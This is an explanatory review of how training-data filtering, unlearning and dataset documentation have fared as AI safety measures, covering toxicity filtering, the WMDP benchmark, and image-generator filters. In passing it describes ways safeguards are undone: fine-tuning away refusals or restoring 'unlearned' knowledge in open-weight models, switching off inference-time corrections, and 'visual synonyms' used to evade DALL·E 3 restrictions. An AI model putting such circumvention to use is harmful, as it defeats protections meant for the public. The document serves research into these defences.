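# What people expected of training data as a safety measure, and how those expectations turned out

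## What did people expect of training data, and how can those expectations be scored?

Training data is the text, images or other material from which an AI model learns. Since about 2018, researchers and developers have made claims about how the handling of this material could affect safety. Four of these claims are specific enough, and old enough, to compare with what happened. People expected that filtering harmful material out of the data would remove harms without reducing the model's abilities; that a large enough dataset would make the choice of data unimportant; that knowledge removed from a model would be gone; and that documenting datasets in writing would change how people build and use them.

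### How a model learns, and where developers can step in

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the model is shown text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. The first and largest stage is pretraining, which uses a very large body of text (or images, for other kinds of model). Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers or people's ratings of the model's own answers. At this stage a model learns to hold a conversation and to decline some requests.

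*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for the view that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and others which found that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about pathogens therefore seems to leave its knowledge of pathogens largely intact. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add further checks around it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and alter its parameters, so they can switch off the checks and fine-tune the refusals away. Much of the interest in training data comes from the hope that nobody can extract knowledge from a model that never learned it.

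Developers can intervene at several points. Before pretraining they choose their sources, and some leave out websites known for adult or toxic content, a practice Casper and colleagues call common but not standardised. They can then filter what they have collected, removing chosen documents, passages or images before the model trains on them. The filter may be a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a smaller model that scores each item. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, states that Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and that filters aimed at individual harms are still to come. Developers can also publish a datasheet or dataset card with the dataset, a standard written account of how they made it, what it contains and what people should use it for. Documentation doesn't change a model directly, so it can only have an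 effect through the people who write or read it. After training, developers can try unlearning, which means changing the model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge.

Every filter discards some harmless material, from which the model could have learned something useful, and lets some harmful material through. Tightening the filter catches more harmful material but also discards more harmless material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explored this trade-off by varying the cut-off of their filters to remove from 3% to 50% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A filter that works on whole documents discards a long, useful article because of one bad paragraph, while a filter that works on tokens can remove just that paragraph. Both kinds need labels that distinguish wanted from unwanted text, and *Beyond Data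 Filtering* (2025) treats getting good labels at scale as the critical difficulty.

Unlearning usually means fine-tuning towards two goals at once. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, train the model to reduce a single quantity:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model's internal activations on hazardous texts move from their original values towards a chosen target. The retain loss rises if the activations on harmless texts drift from their original values, and α sets how much weight that drift carries. The procedure doesn't directly delete facts, so experiments are needed to test whether the knowledge is gone.

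### Measuring what a model has lost

A removal works if the model scores low on the forget domain, the subject its developers want it to lose, and its score on the retain domain, everything they want it to keep, is unchanged. Both scores are compared with those of the same model without the removal. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in forget domain and checked whether performance in biology, a closely related subject, suffered. They tested how well the models predicted medical text, answered medical exam questions, and answered health questions that ordinary people search for.

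Filtering training data is most likely to harm a model's knowledge of subjects close to the one removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons, then checked for side effects on separate parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects. One part kept the 53 subjects that have little to do with biology. Another held only high-school and college biology, which the model was meant to retain. A test of retained knowledge that covered only law and history would have missed any harm to that biology.

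On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random will score about 25%, the chance level. A score well above chance suggests that the model still has some of the knowledge being tested, or that the test itself contains clues to the answers.

The usual test of dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues' published version has 3,668 four-option questions. (The first version had 4,157, the number given in the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.) *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing questions about how to make weapons would help people make them, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours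 and components of dangerous knowledge instead. One asks which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, they also tested models on 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. Scores on the two sets were close, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together.

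WMDP is a rough measure, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model could lose all the relevant knowledge and still score far above the 25% expected from random guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868, and also scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. Some of the security questions are also harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) checked a sample of 128 by hand and found 20 harmless ones, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. By that estimate, a model that started at 58% and lost only its dangerous knowledge would drop to about 30%.

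Another weakness is the set of texts that Li and colleagues supply as the material to forget. *SHRED* (2026) compared keywords and found that 92.9% of the correct answers in biology, but only 46.1% of those in computer security, shared at least one longer word with these texts, and many of the matches were coincidences. If a model's security score stays above chance after unlearning, the method may have failed, or the texts may never have covered the questions.

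All of this concerns knowledge, meaning specific facts or know-how that a model can use. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training documents, whereas a model needs no precise information to be abusive. They suspect that filtering works durably on knowledge but not on propensities, a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Propensities also have no chance level. Researchers prompt the model many times and count how often it misbehaves, often using a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for how rude, hateful or abusive it is likely to seem. The result then depends partly on which text the classifier scores as rude.

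### The four expectations

Each expectation has a strong form and a weak form. Sometimes nobody defended the strong form in print, and it is just the idea repeated without its conditions.

1. Filtering removes harms without costing ability. In the strong form there is no cost at all; in the weak form there is no measurable cost outside the target. O'Brien and colleagues, who report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", state the weak form.
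2. Scale makes data choices unimportant. In the strong form it does not matter what a large enough dataset contains; in the weak form sheer quantity makes up for random noise, such as captions that do not fit their images. Chao Jia and colleagues at Google claimed roughly the weak form in 2021.
3. Removed knowledge is gone. In the strong form nobody can restore it more cheaply than by teaching it to a model that never had it; in the weak form the model no longer shows it under questioning or under the attacks that its developers tried.
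4. Documenting datasets changes practice. In the strong form it changes which data people collect and what they do with it; in the weak form developers come to publish such accounts routinely, and readers learn things from them that they could not otherwise find out. The idea of a standard datasheet goes back to Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2018.

The weak form of the filtering claim is more lenient than it looks, because knowledge inside the target often has good uses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of coding skill, which is useful both in ordinary work and for attacking computer systems. A developer who filters it out loses the ordinary uses too, even if every score outside the target stays the same.

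The main turning points run as follows.

| Year | Turning point | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gebru and colleagues propose datasheets for datasets | Documentation |
| 2021 | Jia and colleagues argue that scale can make up for noisy data | Scale |
| 2021 | Researchers report that filtering out toxic text has costs of its own | Filtering |
| 2024 | Li and colleagues publish WMDP, with an unlearning method that lowers scores on it | Removed knowledge |
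| 2024 | Several teams bring "unlearned" knowledge back with a little further training | Removed knowledge |
| 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues filter weapons-related biology out of pretraining and then try to put it back | Filtering; removed knowledge |
| 2026 | Rathi and Radford filter single tokens and find that the effect grows with model size | Filtering |
| 2026 | Casper and colleagues warn that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard | Removed knowledge |

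### When does a claim count as right?

A claim *held* if sound tests in more than one setting matched its proponents' predictions. It *held in a weaker form* if the tests contradict the original claim but not a narrower version of it. It *failed* if they contradict both. It is *undecided* if there are too few tests, if sound tests disagree, or if the tests measure something too different from what the claim was about. Fixing the narrower versions beforehand keeps them from being adjusted to fit the results.

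Different claims need different tests. A test of filtering should compare models whose training was the same apart from the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the smaller dataset, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total. A loss in performance should count only if it is larger than the usual variation between training runs. A finding of no measurable loss is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that their filters remove a lot of text, which may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

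Scoring expectations about scale requires models of several sizes, because a single size cannot show the effect of more data. A survey is the natural evidence for expectations about documentation. Counting datasheets can support the weak form of the expectation, but the strong form needs signs that someone acted differently because of a datasheet.

One attack that easily restores the knowledge refutes the strong claim that it is gone, but no number of failed attacks can prove that claim. O'Brien and colleagues say their own tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. "Held" can therefore only mean held against attacks up to a certain strength. The usual measure of that strength is tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore what the developers removed from a model whose weights are available. Restoring the knowledge this way is called relearning.

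Model size also limits what a test can settle. The largest models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford's largest had 1.8 billion. That evidence alone could not settle a claim about the biggest commercial systems, however well controlled the experiments were.

A claim should be scored with the conditions its holders attached to it, so that they aren't marked wrong for things they never said. Li and colleagues wrote that unlearned models lack hazardous knowledge even when a user gets past their refusals, and they mainly had in mind models that a company serves from its own computers. They also wrote that their method does not prevent relearning in open-source models. If someone downloads such a model and restores the knowledge with some fine-tuning, that refutes the idea that unlearning deletes what a model knew. Some readers may well have taken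 that idea from the paper, but Li and colleagues had already conceded the point. Their claim would be wrong if someone got the same knowledge out of the model with prompts alone.

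## Did filtering toxic text make language models safer, and at what cost?

A language model trained on web pages can produce insults, slurs and threats. Around 2020, training on cleaner text seemed the natural remedy, and researchers had just gained a way to measure whether it worked.

### What researchers hoped for around 2020

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, split 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web text in half. They gave a model each first half as a prompt and had it generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each continuation by estimating how likely people would be to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

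RealToxicityPrompts reported two figures from the 25 attempts at each prompt: the worst score, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one attempt was toxic. Both describe a model near its worst, which makes sense for a product with many users but is easy to misread. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced toxic text at least once for 48% of the harmless prompts. If those prompts were all equally risky, a rate of only 2.6% per attempt would give that result, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

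OpenAI excluded some offensive Reddit forums when it collected GPT-2's training text, yet 4.3% of the documents still scored as toxic. Gehman and colleagues therefore continued GPT-2's pretraining on harmless documents only. The share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell from 48% to 23%, and the share of toxic prompts that did so fell from 88% to 59%. When they continued the pretraining on toxic documents instead, the share for harmless prompts rose from 48% to 77%. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords lowered that share only from 48% to 43%. Only PPLM, a technique that adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, did better than the extra pretraining. It lowered the share to 17%, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

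These numbers were good evidence that training data matters, but they did not show that cleaning the data before training would solve the problem, and Gehman and colleagues didn't claim so. They had only tried to reduce toxicity in a model already trained on toxic text, and they wondered whether the effects of that text could ever be fully removed. One of their results suggested that cleaner data might not be enough, since the model CTRL still produced toxic text for 44% of the harmless prompts when set to write in the style of Wikipedia. They also warned of a drawback to filtering with Perspective, which might remove text by African American authors because earlier research had found racial bias in such classifiers.

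### What else the filters removed

A year later Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the missing experiment. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a large public collection of web text. For three of the models, they first removed every document whose Perspective score exceeded a cut-off.

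| Training text | Documents kept | Harmless prompts with at least one toxic output | Toxic prompts with at least one toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering worked as people had hoped. But the last step, to the strictest filter, improved results very little for harmless prompts and removed most of the remaining data. That filter discarded 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of the collection's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity.

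Welbl and colleagues also had at least three people judge each sampled output. On average, the raters found the filtered models less toxic, in line with the Perspective scores. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic seemed harmless to the raters. Of the outputs from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Past a certain point, a lower automatic score may be little evidence that the model is less abusive.

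The main measure of how much filtering hurt the models was loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token of a real text (lower is better). The most heavily filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Some of the general decline may have come from having far less varied text to learn from. Human raters noticed hardly any difference in grammar, clarity or consistency, so a casual user would not spot this kind of damage.

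The cost was also uneven. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African American English worse than tweets in white-aligned English, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77. On average, it gave each correct token in the African American English tweets a little under half the probability it gave those in the white-aligned tweets. African American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents. Filtering widened the gap and created another between sentences about female and male actors, which the unfiltered model had predicted equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, it worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective still rated the filtered model's output toxic more often after African American English than after white-aligned English (22% of prompts against 14%), but human raters found no such difference.

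Loss can understate this kind of harm, so a small gap in loss isn't evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is evidence of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove a bound for a different intervention, a filter that rejects some of a finished model's outputs. If every text has at least a probability ε of getting through, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than −(1/n) ln ε. If the filter let through only one in a hundred texts about female actors, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token. Few people would notice that in a table of results, but the filtered model would have almost stopped writing about female actors.

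Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they detoxified GPT-2 after training. They tried four methods, including extra pretraining on harmless text, which had looked promising a year earlier. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. With PPLM, one of the four methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "Muslim".

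Xu and colleagues found the largest disparity with GeDi, a method that combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times after the strongest treatment. Nobody would deploy a model in that state, so the direction of the trend matters more than its end point. Part of the general decline also comes from the mismatch between the online comments used for detoxification and the tweets used for testing. But crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations also saw a disparity, with all the detoxified models more inclined to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

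### How a biased classifier does the damage

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels, and the same reasoning carries over to filtering before pretraining.

1. People label thousands of online comments as toxic or harmless. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. In addition, a lot of real abuse targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear in abusive comments unusually often.
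2. The classifier learns whatever features help it to match the labels. Dialect and identity words do help, so they push its scores up, and a sentence such as "I'm a gay man" gets a higher score than it deserves.
3. The developer picks a cut-off. If it is as low as 0.05, a small undeserved increase in the score is enough to remove a harmless document.
4. The model trains on what remains, which holds less text by and about these groups. There was little of it to begin with, and the model gets worse at predicting it.
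5. The developer tests the model with the same classifier. A model that avoids mentioning gay people now gets a better toxicity score, so part of the damage looks like success.

Fair labels would prevent these problems at the first step, and Welbl and colleagues say the trade-off may be avoidable if future classifiers are less biased. But even a perfect classifier would leave another problem, because a model that has never read abuse has had no chance to learn what abuse looks like.

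### The argument for dealing with toxicity later

That cost mattered to DeepMind when it built Gopher, a large language model it described in 2021. According to Gopher's model card, the developers considered filtering the training data for toxicity but decided against it, citing the findings of Welbl and colleagues. The data did, however, go through Google's SafeSearch filter.

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scaling Language Models* for tackling many harms after pretraining. Pretraining a large model is so expensive that developers rarely do it, so a mistake in the data stays in place until the next pretraining run, while a mistake in fine-tuning is quick to correct. What counts as safe also depends on the use. For example, a chatbot shouldn't insult anyone, but a translation program has to preserve an insult to be accurate. DeepMind also wanted to use the same model both to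 write answers and to judge whether answers were acceptable, which requires familiarity with toxic text. In the Gopher family, the models that produced more toxic text also tended to be better at recognising it.

Rae and colleagues made exceptions for leaks of private information and for poor performance for some languages and social groups, which they thought could be tackled during pretraining. They also called the argument for fixing harms after pretraining an empirical one. If developers could not fix a harm later, the mistake would remain until they trained another model. DeepMind repeated the position a year later in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), again saying that privacy and social justice need attention during pretraining as well as afterwards.

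Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test of the claim that filtering harms recognition of toxic text. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one aspect of the data at a time. They tried five cut-offs for Perspective scores, removing the documents that scored above each one. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removes the least toxic documents, and the resulting models were the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset they used.

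Toxicity filtering also hurt abilities unrelated to toxicity. A filter that kept 61% of C4 cut question-answering performance by 2.7% on average, while an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text and kept 92%, raised it by 1.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the drop may come from having less data, but that is probably not the whole explanation. They also tested quality filters, which keep documents that resemble sources like books and Wikipedia. One that removed 27% of the documents improved question answering by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% reduced it by 2.0%.

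In the data that Longpre and colleagues examined, the more toxic documents had higher text quality than the less toxic ones, and books were both the most toxic source and among the best written. Removing books from the training data reduced toxic output, but it also reduced question-answering performance by 2.7%. Filtering out low-quality text made models more likely to produce toxic text. The team advised developers to prioritise a model's ability to identify toxicity during pretraining and to reduce its toxic output afterwards.

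Toxicity filters aren't aimed at question answering about biology or Wikipedia articles, so losses there count against even the weak form of the expectation. The losses were small, a few per cent, but they appeared in most subjects and grew as the filter became stricter.

### What happened when researchers added toxic text

If toxic text teaches a model to recognise toxicity, adding some might make the model easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, which served as clean text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained each version twice, with different random seeds. The amount of clean text stayed the same throughout, so differences between the models could not come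 from having less of it.

Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. Researchers often picture a concept, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

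Here v(i) is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length one. Entanglement is zero when a concept's direction shares nothing with the others and one when it coincides with another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, and adding examples of it lowered the entanglement. If toxicity behaves the same way in real models, pushing a cleanly trained model away from toxicity will also push it away from unrelated concepts that share toxicity's direction.

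Results from the larger models were consistent with this. Simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained on 25% 4chan data than from those of the model trained on none. A moderate share of 4chan text also improved scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam.

The main experiment added a correction after training, called inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of 30 chosen components away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The shift could be weak, medium or strong. The table compares the clean model with one whose training data was 10% 4chan. It gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic, on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, which consists of passages about demographic groups.

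| Correction | Training text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | Clean | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% 4chan | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | Clean | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% 4chan | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | Clean | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% 4chan | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

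Without correction, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With even a weak correction, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts, with almost no increase in loss. The benefit shrank above 10% 4chan data, though the corrected 4chan models were still less toxic than the corrected clean model.

On ToxiGen, the weakly corrected 4chan model is less toxic than the strongly corrected clean model and has a much lower loss. The advantage is less certain on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan model at the medium setting and the clean model at the strong setting have nearly the same toxicity (14.28 and 13.33) and loss (2.85 and 2.88). On those prompts, a developer could get about the same result from clean data by correcting harder.

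The benefit of the 4chan data also depended on the correction method. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, adding the data lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.27 to 37.62. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the score fell from 38.86 to 27.45. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Under strong correction, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference that could plausibly be chance with so few prompts.

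They describe this as "a definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, which seems too strong. The models are small, 4chan is an extreme source, and the toxicity scores came from Perspective, which has the blind spots that Welbl and colleagues had documented. The experiment does refute the assumption that training on cleaner text necessarily produces a less toxic final model.

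### Rewriting the bad text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models comply with harmful requests, a more dangerous behavior than rudeness. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They gave every model ordinary safety fine-tuning, then fine-tuned each one a little further on harmless school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

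The model trained on the raw web complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues say this is because a model trained without unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That seems plausible, but the comparison only shows that compliance rose, by a fairly modest five points.

Filtering did not appear to reduce ability here. The raw model averaged 42.8% over nine standard tests, and the filtered one averaged 42.7%. But a loss would be hard to detect in models this small. The raw model scored 27.4% on MMLU, barely above chance, and 7.0% on the mathematics test. These results are therefore weak evidence that filtering would not reduce a larger model's ability.

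Maini and colleagues then put the unsafe material back in altered form, one step at a time:

- They had a language model rewrite the mildly unsafe text in an educational style. The caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. Compliance fell to 33.6%.
- They turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons, which brought the figure down to 25.1%.
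- They added essays and articles on why such behaviour is wrong, and it fell to 20.0%.

The last measure inserted a special marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining, so that a search procedure could steer the model away from anything likely to produce the marker. This lowered compliance to 8.4%. Adding the markers only during fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%, which suggests that the timing was important. The average score on the nine standard tests stayed about the same, at 42.9% for the model with the rewritten text, refusals and moral essays.

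This complicates DeepMind's 2021 argument as much as it does the original hope. Rae and colleagues expected that developers could deal with many harms after pretraining. In tests by Maini and colleagues, safety fine-tuning brought every model's compliance with harmful requests close to zero. A little mathematics training then nearly quadrupled the standard model's compliance, but barely changed that of the model with safety built into its pretraining.

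### The view that replaced the first one

Few of these researchers still expect filtering alone to make a model polite. The newer view is that pretraining and later training form a single system, and that developers should choose data for its effect on the finished model. On this view, toxic text is useful because it helps a model recognise abuse and may make abusive behaviour easier to suppress. One likely reason is that toxicity is a matter of how a model tends to behave rather than what it knows.

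Developers still use filtering, but in a narrower role. Beam's developers, for instance, filter for sexual content and personal data, then do separate safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they train one copy of the pretrained model on safety and another on general abilities, and use both as teachers for the final model. Rae and colleagues had already included privacy in their list of exceptions in 2021.

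The two 2025 experiments disagree about what to do with the rest of the toxic text. Li and colleagues leave it unchanged in the training data and correct the model's behaviour while it is running. This could work well for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Users of an open-weight model could switch the correction off, leaving them with a model that scored 49.50 for toxicity on ToxiGen, against 41.40 for the model trained on clean data. Maini and colleagues build the safer behaviour into the weights, which should be harder to undo. However, they tested whether it survived further training on harmless mathematics, and someone who wanted an abusive model would train it on something else.

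## Did removing unsafe images make image generators safe?

Image generators turn a written description, or prompt, into a picture. They learn from captioned images collected from the web, some of which are pornographic or violent. In 2022 the developers OpenAI and Stability AI removed many of these images before training. Both found that their filters had also removed a lot of harmless pictures, especially of people.

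### OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2

In a 2022 post about its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI called data filtering "a powerful tool for limiting undesirable model capabilities". It expected a model trained on unfiltered data to draw graphic images on request, and perhaps sometimes in response to innocent prompts. OpenAI claimed that filtering would reduce harm but did not promise that it would eliminate it.

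OpenAI built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content. It started each one from a few hundred examples, then had people label the images the classifier was most likely to get wrong. It set the cut-offs to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant losing many good ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content policy. The company argued that it could always teach a model more later by fine-tuning, whereas making a model forget is much harder.

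To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content. But when prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its own classifiers might also be biased. It found that filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 9%, which seems too little to explain why almost all the generated CEOs were men. Perhaps the filters removed women from some kinds of picture far more than others, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small imbalance,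 but we can't tell which from word counts over the whole dataset.

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more influence during training. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each image the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the image counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of identifying the broad kinds of image that the filter had made scarcer. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. The reweighted model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had seen bias.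 However, reweighting cannot restore the variety in the discarded images.

A year later, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexualised images, occasionally from harmless prompts such as one about a picnic in a park. Testers also got around restrictions with "visual synonyms", such as asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. Alongside the filters, OpenAI added refusals, lists of blocked words and a classifier that checks finished images.

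### Stable Diffusion 2 and the missing people

Stability AI publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion models, so it could not rely on checks around the model in the same way. According to Fortune (2022), founder Emad Mostaque told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes training the new version on part of LAION-5B, a large public dataset of web images, after removing adult content with a detector made by LAION, which also made the dataset.

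The detector estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. For version 2.0, the developers used a cut-off of 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, which excluded even images with a fairly low probability of being unsafe. Stability AI published version 2.1 within weeks, in December 2022. The developers had trained the smaller of its two main models for another 220,000 steps, on top of 1.4 million, with the cut-off raised to 0.98, so that the filter removed only images rated almost certain to be unsafe.

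Stability AI explained in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it changed the filter because the first one had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". As a result, users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company credited the new dataset with better buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, and said version 2.1 improved anatomy and hands.

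Stability AI's account of the filter's drawbacks is credible, since the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of its own release, but it isn't a measurement. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use. Users complained that it had become harder to imitate particular artists or depict celebrities, which Mostaque blamed on the way the tool encodes data, not on the filter. Version 2.1 had more training as well as a looser filter, so either could explain the improvement in hands. The model card warns that faces and people may not come out properly, but it is adapted from the cards of earlier models and doesn't give a cause.

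The filter did not make the models safe either. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that obtained sexually explicit images from the Stable Diffusion 2 models. The Decoder reported that Mostaque had answered critics of the filter by pointing out that users could restore adult content by fine-tuning the models.

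### A controlled test of the dose

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator many times, varying the share of unsafe images in its training data. The full dataset held 7.94 million images, all made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe, using nine categories of harm that included violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers removed these images for the cleanest model and duplicated them to raise the share to 5% and 9.6% for the most contaminated ones.

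Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit unsafe images. LlavaGuard then judged the images. The last column gives FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones (lower is better).

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID |
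|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% (as collected) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 27.7 |

More unsafe images in training led to more unsafe images in the output, but with diminishing effect. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the relationship with a curve, where *p* is the unsafe share in per cent:

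unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The fraction equals one half when *p* is 1.2, the dataset's original level of contamination, so the curve reaches half of the possible increase there. The curve has four adjustable numbers and was fitted to only seven models, so it describes these results rather than establishing a general law. Still, the measurements suggest that filtering helps mainly when it removes nearly all the unsafe images. Reducing their share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than a point, while reducing it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four. With the amount of training held fixed, unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe images rather than their number.

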